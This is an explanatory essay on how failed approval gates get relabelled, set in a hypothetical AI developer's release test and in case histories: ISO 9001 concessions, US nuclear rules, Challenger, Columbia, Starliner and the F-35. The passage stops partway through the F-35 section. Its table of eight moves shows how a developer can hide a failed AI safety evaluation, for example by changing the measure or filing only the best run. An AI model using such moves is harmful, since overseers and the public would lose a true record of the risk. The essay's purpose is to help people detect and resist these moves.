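# How failed approval gates are relabelled, and the safeguards against it

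## What an approval gate is and how a failed one can be relabelled

An approval gate is a decision point at which work may continue only if it meets a stated criterion. Space agencies set gates before a launch, drug regulators before a drug is sold, and AI developers before a model is released. Quality managers call the permission to continue a "release". The European Union Agency for Railways, in *Release*, quotes the definition from ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary of quality management, which is permission to proceed to the next stage of a process.

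A gate works only while failing it has a consequence, and people can remove the consequence without changing the thing that failed. They can regrade the failure, waive it, measure it another way, or decide that the gate never covered the case. Any such change to the recorded status, grade or scope of a result is a reclassification, which may be right. Relabelling is a reclassification that removes a failure from the record, or removes its consequences, without new evidence that the risk is lower.

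### The parts of a gate

A hypothetical AI developer has one written rule for new models. Before release, testers give the model each of 1,000 prompts five times. A prompt counts against the model if any of the five answers is harmful, and at most 5% of the prompts may count against it.

The criterion is that whole written condition, including its measure (the share of prompts that draw at least one harmful answer) and its limit (5%). The gate also needs a scope, which here is every model that the developer offers to the public, and a decision-maker, here the head of safety. Finally, it needs a consequence for failing, which here is that the developer must retrain the model and repeat the test before the public may use it.

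The model gives harmful answers to 80 prompts, or 8%. That is too many to put down to bad luck, since a model with a true rate of 5% would score between about 3.6% and 6.4% in nineteen tests out of twenty, and 8% is well above that range. So the model has failed, and the rule allows only one next step. But every part of the gate is written text that somebody in the company has the power to edit.

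### Eight moves after a failed test

The table shows each move applied to the 8% result. The right-hand column shows what a reader would later find in the developer's file.

| Move | What the developer does | Entry in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the finding | Changes its severity grade, the category that fixes what must happen next, from "blocks release" to "minor" | "8%. Minor. Fix in a later version." |
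| Waive the criterion | Gives formal permission to go ahead although the model missed the limit | "8% against a limit of 5%. Waived for this release." |
| Replace the measure | Counts a prompt only if at least three of the five answers are harmful | "3.1%. Pass." |
| Move the limit | Raises it from 5% to 10% | "8% against a limit of 10%. Pass." |
| Narrow the scope | Calls the release a "research preview" and reads the rule as covering only full releases | "Not applicable." |
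| Grant a conditional pass | Approves now in exchange for a promise to retrain within 90 days | "8%. Approved. Retraining due in 90 days." |
| Use another approval route | Files the model as an update to an older one that scored 9%; updates need only do no worse | "No worse than predecessor. Approved." |
| Never record a failure | Calls the test a rehearsal | No entry |

The model is the same in every row. Anyone who repeated the original test would again find about 8%, and the public would get the same harmful answers.

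These methods differ in how much an outsider could reconstruct afterwards. The waiver leaves the 8% result beside the 5% limit, where anyone can question it. NASA's waivers of launch constraints before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 were of this kind. Regrading keeps the number but classes it as unimportant. A new measure is harder to see through because the 3.1% is true, but it shouldn't be compared with a 5% limit that the company wrote for a different and stricter way of counting. JPMorgan's switch to a new risk model in 2012, after one of its units had broken a risk limit, raises the same problem.

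A developer can narrow a rule's scope by degrees. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 prompts are in languages other than English, and 45 of the 80 failures come from them. If the developer decides that the rule only ever applied to English, 35 failures remain among 800 prompts, which is 4.4%, and the model passes. The developer can extend the same reasoning to exclude the whole model from the rule. This is a not-applicable finding, a decision that the criterion does not cover the case and so the model need not meet it.

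If a conditional pass requires retraining by day 90, and the only result of missing that deadline is a new one, the requirement has in effect been waived without anyone signing a waiver.

The relabelling in the last row of the table can succeed by chance alone. Suppose the developer uses a smaller set of 100 prompts. A model with a true rate of 8% will then score 5% or less about 18% of the time. If the developer runs five fresh sets, calls the failed ones rehearsals and files the best, it has about a 63% chance of a pass. Every figure in the file is genuine, but the file is worthless as evidence because a reader can't interpret the filed run without the other four.

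### When changing the label is right

Tests can be wrong. Graders make mistakes, evidence arrives late, and an engineer in a hurry may give a trivial fault the most serious grade available. An organisation that could never correct a first result would be stuck with its errors, and its staff would probably learn to avoid writing things down. Four questions help to separate a justified reclassification from relabelling:

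1. Is there new evidence about the risk?
2. Did someone propose the change before or after the result was known?
3. Who approved it?
4. Does the original result stay visible?

In the 8% example, suppose the developer's grading program wrongly marks a refusal as harmful whenever it repeats the user's words. Reviewers read the answers to the 80 failed prompts and find that 34 are false alarms. This new evidence bears directly on the risk. It leaves 46 failures, or 4.6%, so the model appears to have passed.

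Rereading only the failures is also an incomplete correction, because it can lower the rate but never raise it. If the reviewers also read the answers to the 920 prompts that passed, they may find some harmful ones that the program missed. If they find 12, the corrected figure is 58 prompts in 1,000, or 5.8%, and the model still fails.

A change to a test needs stronger justification if it is made after the result is known, because people tend to look for faults in a test when they dislike its result and to leave other tests unexamined. The change may still be right, since a surprising result may be what revealed the fault. A fair check would be to run the repaired test on the developer's earlier models too, including those that passed comfortably.

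The approver should be an independent authority, meaning a person or body that can refuse the change and is not responsible for schedule, cost or sales. Whether the head of safety qualifies depends on whom she reports to and what happened the last time she refused a change. To make changes visible, the developer needs a decision record, which is a dated file with the original result, each later change, the reason for it and the name of whoever approved it. In the grading example, the record would include the 8%, the 4.6% and the 5.8%.

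Whether a change is relabelling depends on the evidence for it. Outsiders can use the change's timing, approval and visibility to judge how far to trust a claim that such evidence exists. Evidence can also show that the first grade was wrong. If the company's table of grades, written long before the test, lists a fault like this one as "minor", then the first grade overstated the risk and changing it is a correction.

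Even an open waiver fits the definition of relabelling, because it lifts the consequence of failing without any evidence that the risk is lower. A decision-maker can have decent reasons for accepting a known risk, for instance when delay would do more harm. Because the waiver is open, other people can see the decision and object.

### Concessions in ISO 9001

Manufacturers faced this problem long before AI developers did, when a part failed inspection and somebody wanted to ship it anyway. Clause 8.7 of ISO 9001, the standard used to certify organisations' quality systems, covers such "nonconforming outputs". *What happens when something goes wrong?*, a guide from the software vendor Mango, lists the options: correcting the problem; segregating, containing, returning or suspending the product; informing the customer; or getting a concession.

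A concession is permission to use or release something that does not meet its requirements. According to a note in the ISO definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Concession* reproduces, this permission is generally limited to a specific use and to a limited quantity or period. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "deviation permit" as permission, given before a product is made, to depart from its requirements. A concession is given afterwards, when the product already has the defect.

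Auditor Training Online's *ISO 9001 Clause 8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs* uses the example of a red product that should have been green. The maker can repaint it and put it through all the normal checks again. CertBetter's *Guide to ISO 9001 Clause 8.7 Control of Nonconforming Outputs* says that many businesses skip this recheck, and that this is one of the most common audit findings. The maker can also ship the product red under a concession, with everyone aware that it is red. Or the maker can regrade it and sell it as a red product to somebody who ordered red. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Regrade* defines regrading as altering a product's grade so that it conforms to requirements other than the original ones.

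Regrading in that sense is honest because the product goes to a different use. An AI developer could do the same with the 8% model by offering it only for a task that had a 10% limit all along. If the developer instead calls the 8% "minor" and releases the model to the original public, it relabels the model without the change of use that makes regrading safe.

Clause 8.7.2, as quoted by Auditor Training Online, requires the organisation to keep documented information that describes the nonconformity, the actions taken and any concessions obtained, and that identifies the authority who decided. A new edition of the standard came out on 16 September 2026, and according to QMS2GO's *ISO 9001:2026 Transition Center for Manufacturers*, certified organisations have until 30 September 2029 to move to it. The new edition appears to keep all four items, since ISO 9001 Checklist's *8.7 Control of Nonconforming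 Outputs* lists them for 2026, though that guide predates the final text.

Judged by the four questions, this does well on visibility, since the defect must stay in the file next to the permission. It only partly meets the test for approval, because the organisation has to name whoever decided, but the four items allow that person to be the sales director. None of the items is evidence about risk, so a company could meet all four with a form on which a manager accepts a dangerous part without giving a reason.

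### Nonconforming items in US nuclear rules

Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50, Appendix B) sets eighteen quality criteria for the structures, systems and components that prevent accidents or limit their consequences at nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. The government first published the criteria in 1970, and CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces the text as amended in March 2026.

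Several of the criteria protect the gate itself. Test procedures must include the acceptance limits from the design documents, so testers cannot choose a limit on the day. The people who did the work may not inspect it. Work may not go past a mandatory "hold point" without the consent of the company's designated representative. Stamps, tags or labels show which items have passed, so that nobody installs an unchecked one by accident.

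Under Criterion XV, the company must have measures to identify, document and segregate items that fail and to notify the organisations affected. It must then accept, reject, repair or rework each item under a documented procedure. Criterion XVI also requires the company to find the cause of a "significant" problem, prevent it from recurring and report it to management. Quality assurance staff must have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", which is close to the definition of an independent authority. Changes to documents such as procedures go back for approval to the organisation that approved the original. Auditors must not have direct responsibility for the area they audit.

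Appendix B still leaves room for relabelling. Criterion XV allows "accept" as one of the four outcomes but gives no test for when acceptance is reasonable. The duty to find a cause applies only to "significant" problems, so whoever grades a problem also decides whether anyone has to investigate it. A company may also designate a different organisation to approve a document change. These gaps do not make Appendix B weak by the standards of other industries, but a nuclear inspector would recognise all the moves in the table.

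The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces Criterion XV. NRC's *10 CFR 50 Appendix B Notices of Nonconformance (NON) and Violation (NOV)* includes inspection reports with findings against Namco Controls in August 2016 and Energy Steel and Supply in August 2024. But rules alone have not been enough. Congress once asked the NRC to study quality problems in nuclear plant construction. According to NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance*, the root cause of the major problems was that some utility managements failed, or were unable, to run a system that controlled the whole project.

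Another section of Part 50 states a test for departing from a requirement. A plant that wants an alternative to certain engineering codes must show either that the alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that compliance would bring hardship without a compensating gain in quality or safety. The first option requires evidence about risk. Under the second, the company can argue from cost but must still address what safety would be lost. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule of July 2026, would keep both options and let plants request alternatives to more of the agency's code requirements.

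The same proposal includes Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B that the NRC describes as consistent with ISO 9001 and the nuclear industry's quality standard. The NRC would approve each company's quality system and any later changes to it, and independent assessors would need authority and freedom from their management. The comment period closed on 31 August, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 26 February 2027 as the planned date of the final rule.

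Appendix T would match the strictness of the checks to each part's importance for safety. Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that it would also relax or remove NRC oversight of suppliers on the same graded basis. There is a sensible case for spending less effort on less important parts, but more would depend on the first grade a part receives. A company that wanted lighter checks would have a reason to argue for a low grade before any testing.

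## NASA: waived launch constraints, a downgraded foam strike and an undeclared mishap

NASA grades the parts of a spacecraft before flight and the things that go wrong afterwards. Investigators have reconstructed how those grades changed, or failed to change, in three cases. In the first two, the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia were lost in January 1986 and February 2003, each with its crew of seven. In the third, Boeing's Starliner capsule briefly lost control in 2024 with two astronauts aboard, and NASA took twenty months to classify the flight as a mishap.

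### Challenger: a stricter grade, then a waiver

Each shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in steel segments. At each "field joint" between segments, two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas inside, the second as a backup for the first.

In a 1977 test, Thiokol pumped water into a motor case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The metal at the joint bent apart, though the designers had expected it to close up. This "joint rotation" reduced the squeeze on the rings. In October, Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers doubted that the effect would cause significant problems. The two sides were still arguing over the measurements when Challenger flew, according to the Rogers Commission's 1986 *Report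 of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

NASA sorted parts by what their failure could do. A "Criticality 1" part could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew if it failed. A "Criticality 1R" part had the same stakes but also a backup. In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as 1R, although it acknowledged in the same entry that nobody could verify the backup seal once the pressure passed about 40% of its expected maximum. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at the time of the accident, told the commission that he would have rated a part described that way as a 1.

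Marshall's managers accepted Ray's point after further tests in 1982, and on 17 December they regraded the joint to Criticality 1. This was a good reclassification by the standards of the previous section, since new evidence led to a stricter grade. It also meant that the joint needed a waiver to fly, because, as the Rogers Commission explained, NASA's rules required nearly every subsystem to withstand a failure and still finish the mission safely.

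NASA granted the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and another official, Richard Kohrs, told the commission that its purpose was to let that launch go ahead. Michael Weeks, the associate administrator who signed it, denied any connection with the launch. He said people in the programme considered the boosters one of the least worrisome things they had. The waiver did not go through the board that formally controlled such changes, although the board's representatives signed it.

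On paper, NASA had accepted that the crew's safety depended on a single seal, but the people who approved the waiver did not think they had accepted that. Glynn Lunney, then the programme manager, testified that he expected the second seal to work except in the rare case where the dimensions of the parts all combined unfavourably. Marshall's booster managers believed the same. Neither the list of critical items nor the waiver contains that caveat, and Thiokol's written case for flying with one seal included a test result suggesting that the second seal would hold.

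The waiver was open, but the old grade was still used alongside the new one. Most problem reports from Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R, and so did the problem-tracking system on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. A manager who read only those reports would have believed that the joint had a backup.

### Six launches under a constraint

The shuttle's O-rings were not designed to touch hot gas, but after the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. By early 1984 NASA and Thiokol were treating erosion as acceptable within a limit. Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5%. NASA approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

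Erosion exceeded the limit on flight 51-B in April 1985. When Thiokol took apart one of the flight's nozzle joints, where the nozzle meets the motor, it found that the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had lost 0.032 inches. That February, Thiokol had forecast losses of at most 0.070 inches for the primary ring and 0.004 inches for the secondary. The commission calculated that if the forecast for a field joint were wrong by the same proportion, erosion there would reach 0.225 inches, nearly twice the deepest cut at which a test ring had still sealed.

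Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, and the centre's problem assessment committee responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next vehicle. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The table shows what inspectors found after each one.

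| Flight | Launched | Nozzle joints | Field joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Heat marks on one ring | No damage |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | Erosion in two places on one ring | No damage |
| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | No damage | No damage |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | Erosion on one ring | Gas past the primary ring in two joints |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Erosion on two rings, gas past one of them | No damage |
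| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | Erosion on one ring, gas past another | Erosion on one ring |

Five of the six came back with signs of hot gas in a nozzle joint, so it's hard to see how anyone could have concluded that the problem would not occur on the next flight. But Mulloy said a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the review before each launch and showing that the damage was within NASA's experience. The test had changed from whether the problem would recur to whether it was worse than before, so every damaged ring that held made the next launch easier to approve. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared this to Russian roulette, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan later called the pattern the normalisation of deviance.

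Mulloy had a technical argument. Before each launch, technicians checked the seals by pumping air into the joint. At the old pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, the protective putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so NASA raised the pressure to 200 to blow through the putty and expose a bad ring. But holes in the putty also let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Nozzle joints had been damaged on 12% of flights before an earlier pressure increase and 56% after it, and the figure reached 88% once technicians used 200. Mulloy agreed in testimony that the leak check was one cause of the holes.

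The constraint also covered only the nozzle joint, which NASA still graded 1R. It left out the field joint, which NASA graded 1 and which later failed on Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why, suggesting that if the erosion model had failed so badly for one joint, it was at least suspect for the other. Mulloy said he hadn't really thought about it before. His best reconstruction of the reasoning was that damage to a secondary ring had been new, and that technicians already checked the field joints at the higher pressure.

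Mulloy both imposed the constraint and waived it, and he was not independent, since he was also responsible for having the boosters ready to launch. NASA's rules provided a check on him by requiring project offices to report launch constraints to the programme manager's office at the Johnson Space Center, known as Level II, but Marshall did not report this one. The Rogers Commission found that neither Aldrich at Level II nor Jesse Moore, the headquarters official who chaired the final review, knew of the constraint or of any of the six waivers. Mulloy testified that everyone had known about the O-ring problem, but the commission found no mention of it in the several inches of readiness papers for Challenger's flight.

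Some of this silence was NASA policy. In March 1983, three weeks before the waiver for the joint, Level II changed its reporting rules so that Marshall no longer had to pass on most flight safety problems. The safety director at Johnson who proposed the change later said he had wanted to streamline the system for routine operations.

### A problem closed five days before launch

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote a request to close the O-ring problems and gave 17 reasons. His colleague Allan McDonald forwarded it to NASA in a letter that also said Thiokol would not fully resolve the problem for some time. Normally a problem was closed only after engineers had fixed it and verified the fix. When the chairman, William Rogers, asked Russell why he would close a problem he was still trying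 to fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

An 18 December entry in Marshall's tracking system recorded the contractor's request. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger launched, someone added that the "problem is considered closed".

Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear testified that the closure was a mistake. They said that they had rejected Thiokol's proposal and that the staff who ran the system had entered the closure anyway, while the letter was still under review. Mulloy said this was why the constraint did not come up at the readiness review for Challenger.

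The dates only partly support him. The final review was on 15 January, eight days before the closing entry, so only the December entry could have kept the constraint off its agenda. The commission also found no mention of the constraint in the readiness briefings for any earlier flight, when the problem was plainly open. Quality staff used the system to remind reviewers of open problems, so the closure may have removed one last reminder. But since July, senior managers had been approving launches without hearing of the constraint.

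On a call the night before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying with the joints below 53°F, the coldest in their experience. Thiokol's managers first supported them and then reversed the recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle projects, told the commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the call. The commission thought it highly unlikely that NASA would have launched if the people deciding had known all the facts.

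It found that managers at Mulloy's level believed there was ample margin and that Moore was misled unintentionally, and it did not accuse Marshall of deliberate deception. It put more weight on how safety oversight was organised and staffed. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, but he had one person who spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another who spent a tenth.

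### Columbia: an "action" with a movable deadline

Pieces of foam insulation broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank on almost every flight, although the design requirements did not allow this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report described how managers came to accept the foam loss and to treat the damage as something to repair between flights rather than a safety risk in flight.

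In October 2002, on flight STS-112, a large piece of foam broke off the bipod ramp and hit one of the boosters. The ramp was a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, near the struts that held the orbiter to the tank. NASA had classed every known earlier loss from that spot as an "in-flight anomaly", and the specialists who studied the launch pictures recommended the same label again. The shuttle programme's requirements board rejected that label and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a correction.

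Engineers had to resolve an in-flight anomaly before the next launch or make a case for flying with it unresolved, whereas an action needed only a due date. The requirements board set the due date for the foam action at 5 December, although it expected the next shuttle, STS-113, to launch in November. The date then slipped until after the following flight, Columbia's. NASA therefore flew twice before the tank project had to explain the foam loss. On the second flight, in January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing, and the orbiter broke up during its return on 1 February.

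The requirements board chose the weaker label partly because foam loss had stopped looking dangerous and partly because of the schedule. NASA's leaders had set a date for delivering Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, and the investigation board found that this goal encouraged shuttle managers to keep flying after STS-112. Stopping to solve the foam problem could have taken a long time, because NASA did not fully understand why foam came off and had no qualified way to inspect it once it was on the tank. Both findings are in Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

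It is doubtful that the stricter label would have saved Columbia. NASA had used it for earlier foam losses from the ramp and had kept flying. At the readiness review for STS-113, managers justified launching by arguing, roughly, that the ramp had not changed and that no earlier loss had endangered a flight. They could have used the same argument to close an anomaly. Still, under that label, the tank project would have had to defend the argument as the answer to a formal safety question before the launch could go ahead. The programme's safety staff might then have objected, although according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board they stayed silent while the organisation tolerated foam loss without sufficient engineering justification.

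### The technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended giving responsibility for the shuttle's technical requirements, and the sole power to waive them, to an independent technical engineering authority rather than to the people who had to deliver launches. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost.

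Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint, and the requirements board could not have downgraded an anomaly to an action. The power to define anomalies matters as much as the power to grant waivers, because a manager who can decide that an event was not an anomaly will seldom need a waiver.

NASA built a more spread-out system. Its *Technical Authority FAQs* describes selected individuals, at several levels of the organisation, who provide independent oversight of programmes and projects. The system has three branches: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. NASA says the system implements the board's recommendation. A project that wants relief from a requirement applies to the technical authority at its own level. In an example from NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a project takes an engineering waiver to the project chief engineer.

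There is a reasonable case for this design. A chief engineer who works with the hardware every day can spot a weak argument that a distant office would miss, and can answer requests in time to be useful. But the engineer also works every day with the people making those requests, which creates pressure to approve them. Formal independence probably reduces that pressure but does not remove it.

Some outside reviewers argued that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before flying again, and had missed chances to deal with the dysfunctional behaviour that both accident inquiries described. The reviewers had written their observations before the first flight after Columbia, and SpaceRef published their statement.

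### Starliner: control lost, no mishap declared

After the shuttle retired in 2011, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station. The fixed-price contracts, awarded in 2014, were worth $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. NASA chose two companies so that one vehicle could fly if the other was late or grounded. SpaceX first flew a crew in 2020. Boeing's Starliner launched with its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, on 5 June 2024.

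As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed. It could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw was degraded. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked. The Space Review's *We failed them*, which quotes at length from the investigation report NASA released in February 2026, notes that the investigators praised the decision to continue. Backing away for another attempt, or heading straight back to Earth, could have made the thruster problems worse.

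NASA spent the summer studying the failures and brought Starliner home empty in September. On the way down, a thruster in the crew module also failed, which left one working thruster for that axis of control. The investigators wrote that if that one had also failed with people on board, the crew would have died. Wilmore and Williams came back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, after a test flight NASA had planned to last eight to 14 days.

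Tests before Starliner's first uncrewed flight, in 2019, had already shown that its thrusters might get hotter than the limits to which Boeing had qualified them. Ten thrusters failed on that flight and three on the second uncrewed flight, in 2022. According to NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote that the inquiries after those flights had often stopped at the immediate cause or had accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly".

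NASA then agreed to accept the thruster risk for the flight with a crew. The investigators found that it did so without resolving the basic question of the heat limits, "effectively mischaracterizing the severity and operational impact of the thermal risks". Managers who accept a risk rely on somebody's description of it, and according to the investigators this description was wrong. The managers who signed the shuttle joint's waiver in 1983 also misunderstood the risk they were accepting, because they thought the backup seal would nearly always work.

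A second failure of classification came after the docking. NASA reserves the label "Type A mishap" for its most serious incidents. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) gives the three criteria, any one of which is enough:

- direct costs of $2 million or more from mission failure and property damage
- the loss of a crewed aircraft or spacecraft
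- an unexpected departure from controlled flight, with some exceptions

Isaacman said the costs had exceeded the limit by a factor of 100, which works out to about $200 million. The thruster failures had also interrupted control of the spacecraft. Yet at the time NASA did not declare a mishap, or even a "high-visibility close call", the label it had given the uncrewed 2019 flight.

Everyone involved knew about the loss of control at once, yet NASA did not declare a mishap then or in the months after the cost had grown. The cost could innocently explain only an early delay, because it had hardly begun to accumulate on the day of the docking. Isaacman wrote in his letter to NASA's staff that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the decision. At his press conference, WOGX's *Boeing Starliner* reported, he acknowledged internal pressure to keep Boeing on track and said that the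 agency should have applied the label earlier.

The Type A label would have required an independent investigation. Instead, the Commercial Crew Program, the NASA office that managed the Starliner contract, at first investigated itself. Isaacman called this inconsistent with NASA's safety culture. NASA did not charter an independent team until February 2025, eight months after the launch. The team finished in November 2025 and recommended the Type A label, partly so that the event would enter NASA's mishap database, where other programmes could learn from it. NASA adopted the label on 19 February 2026.

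The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that advises NASA and reports to Congress, thought the failure to declare a mishap or close call had also done harm while the astronauts were still in orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said a declaration soon after the docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. Instead, NASA held a series of meetings without a published agenda, and people went to every one for fear of missing the decision. Some told the investigators about yelling, and one described "probably the ugliest environment that I've been in".

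Isaacman said that he was not comparing Starliner with the Challenger and Columbia disasters. Both carry the Type A label, but so does a NASA research aircraft that had recently landed with its wheels up and hurt nobody. The low threshold makes the original omission harder to defend, because NASA could have applied the label without judging that the flight had nearly killed its crew.

### Why the post-Columbia reform was not enough

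The investigators named three root causes, none of which concerns who signs waivers. NASA had taken a "hands-off approach" at the start of the commercial programme and so lacked the data to judge the spacecraft. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate during design, so the thrusters operated outside the range Boeing had qualified them for. And people in the programme shared a culture of valuing two successful providers so highly that they accepted more risk.

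The first cause directly undermines a technical authority, because an engineer with the authority to refuse a variance still needs to know what is wrong with it. NASA's engineers had worked with the shuttle's hardware for decades and had the test results, even if the results did not reach the right people. But Isaacman wrote that Starliner's design and testing had weaknesses that NASA did not fully understand, although it had approved Boeing's variances from the start.

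The culture problem affected the burden of proof. Some interviewees felt that NASA staff had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show that it was safe. Some saw optimistic presentations by senior figures at Boeing and in the NASA programme as lobbying. Interviewees also described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Even with a separate budget and reporting line, a technical authority can be the only participant in a meeting who doesn't need the launch to be approved.

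The reform also seems to have left open a gap that the investigation board had tried to close. The board had wanted the independent authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, but in 2024 people worried about the programme's standing could evidently still influence whether a mishap was declared. The foam "action" had exposed the same weakness in 2002. A strict rule on waivers does not address it, because no one has to waive the consequences of an undeclared mishap.

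NASA did act on doubts in 2024, when it sent Starliner home without its crew despite considerable damage to Boeing's reputation and its own. In 1986, by contrast, the engineers' objections never reached the officials who could have stopped the launch. The reforms after Columbia may deserve part of the credit for the 2024 decision, although the evidence does not show how much.

NASA has accepted the investigators' report as final. Isaacman promised "leadership accountability" and said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion system. Aerospace America reported at the time that the root cause of the thruster failures was still unknown. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, said "the agency failed" Wilmore and Williams.

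Boeing thanked NASA for the investigation and did not dispute it. The company said that in the 18 months since the flight it had made substantial progress on the technical problems and had driven cultural changes that matched the findings. Its statement did not address the failure to declare the flight a mishap or the criticism of managers' behaviour. Both organisations still want two crew vehicles, and Isaacman defended that goal at the same press conference, saying America benefits from having more than one way to reach orbit.

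## The F-35: serious defects moved to a lower category

NASA's managers kept the shuttle flying after a foam strike by giving the strike a weaker label. US defence officials faced a similar choice with the F-35 fighter. In June 2018, a review board moved 19 of the aircraft's most serious defects to a lower category in one meeting. The programme's managers say they followed a proper process, but critics say the board changed the paperwork to meet a deadline.

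The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions: the F-35A for the Air Force, the F-35B, which can land vertically, for the Marine Corps, and the F-35C for the Navy's aircraft carriers. In 2018 the Department of Defense expected to spend more than $406 billion on developing and buying it, more than on any other weapon. The department was buying the jets while still testing them, so a late fix meant reworking aircraft the services already had. The department put the total cost of this rework at $1.4 billion, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

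### Category 1 and Category 2

Test engineers who find a defect recommend a category for it. The testing agencies, the armed services and the F-35 programme office then review the recommendation and agree on a category.

Category 1 covers defects that could jeopardise safety, security or another critical requirement. Marine Corps Times gives a fuller definition, which includes defects that could kill or severely injure someone, damage or destroy the aircraft, stop the production line, or keep the jet from performing well enough for its missions. Category 2 covers defects that could impede or constrain a mission. Each category has its own priority levels, so a defect moved from Category 1 to Category 2 can still be a high priority within Category 2.

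The programme had to resolve open Category 1 defects before it began formal operational testing, which assesses the aircraft under realistic combat conditions. Department rules also required it to resolve them before full-rate production, when the department would commit to 77 or more jets a year, unless the official making that decision approved an exception. A defect moved to Category 2 no longer blocked either gate, and nobody had to change the aircraft or ask for an exception.

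In January 2018 the F-35 had 966 open defects, 111 of them in Category 1. The programme office wanted to start operational testing that autumn and get approval for full-rate production in October 2019. It had concluded a year earlier that it could not resolve every defect within the cost and schedule of the development contract. After a review with the services, it decided that only about 30% needed resolving before development ended. It would leave at least 25 of the Category 1 defects until after the full-rate decision. Officials told GAO that this was reasonable because all the aircraft's capabilities had met their minimum requirements.

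### "Fixed" or "resolved"

GAO first recommended that the department fix all critical defects before full-rate production. The department refused because its own policy used the word "resolved", which the department said allowed alternatives to a technical fix. GAO changed its wording to match the policy, and the department agreed.

The department counted a defect as resolved if engineers had fixed it, it had an approved workaround, or officials had formally accepted it. The programme office said in Navy Times' *Watchdog group to Pentagon* (2018) that a workaround needed approval from a service's operational test agency. Under a literal reading of GAO's revised recommendation, the department could comply fully and leave all 111 defects in the aircraft.

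A total of "resolved" defects combines those that were fixed, those that pilots work around, and those that were accepted as they are. Using one word for all three has a practical justification, because fixing some defects costs more than it is worth. But the three outcomes need very different evidence. Testers can check whether a fix works and whether pilots can manage a workaround, while accepting a defect may require only a signature.

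### The meeting of 4 June 2018

The F-35 Deficiency Review Board met the day before GAO published its report. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a group that campaigns against waste and abuse in military spending, obtained the minutes. POGO's *F-35 Program Cutting Corners to “Complete” Development* reported that the board had moved 19 defects from Category 1 to Category 2, and that there was no plan to correct 10 of them.

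In a few cases the board followed the test engineers' recommendation. For the rest, POGO found no apparent justification in the minutes. Three changes were recorded as "per direction" of the F-35's director of engineering, Jay Fiebig, who was not at the meeting; his deputy, Joe Krumenacker, chaired it. Fiebig may have studied the evidence beforehand, but these entries don't give his reasons.

POGO described three of the defects in detail:

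- When a pilot ejects, the aircraft's transponder does not automatically send the emergency code. Unless the pilot switches it by hand first, hours could pass before anyone knows about the crash. The board moved this from high priority in Category 1 to high priority in Category 2.
- Pilots can see the target coordinates they send to a guided bomb but not the ones the bomb has stored. When friendly troops are close to the target, the rules require pilots to read the coordinates back to a controller on the ground. The board made the same change of grade here.
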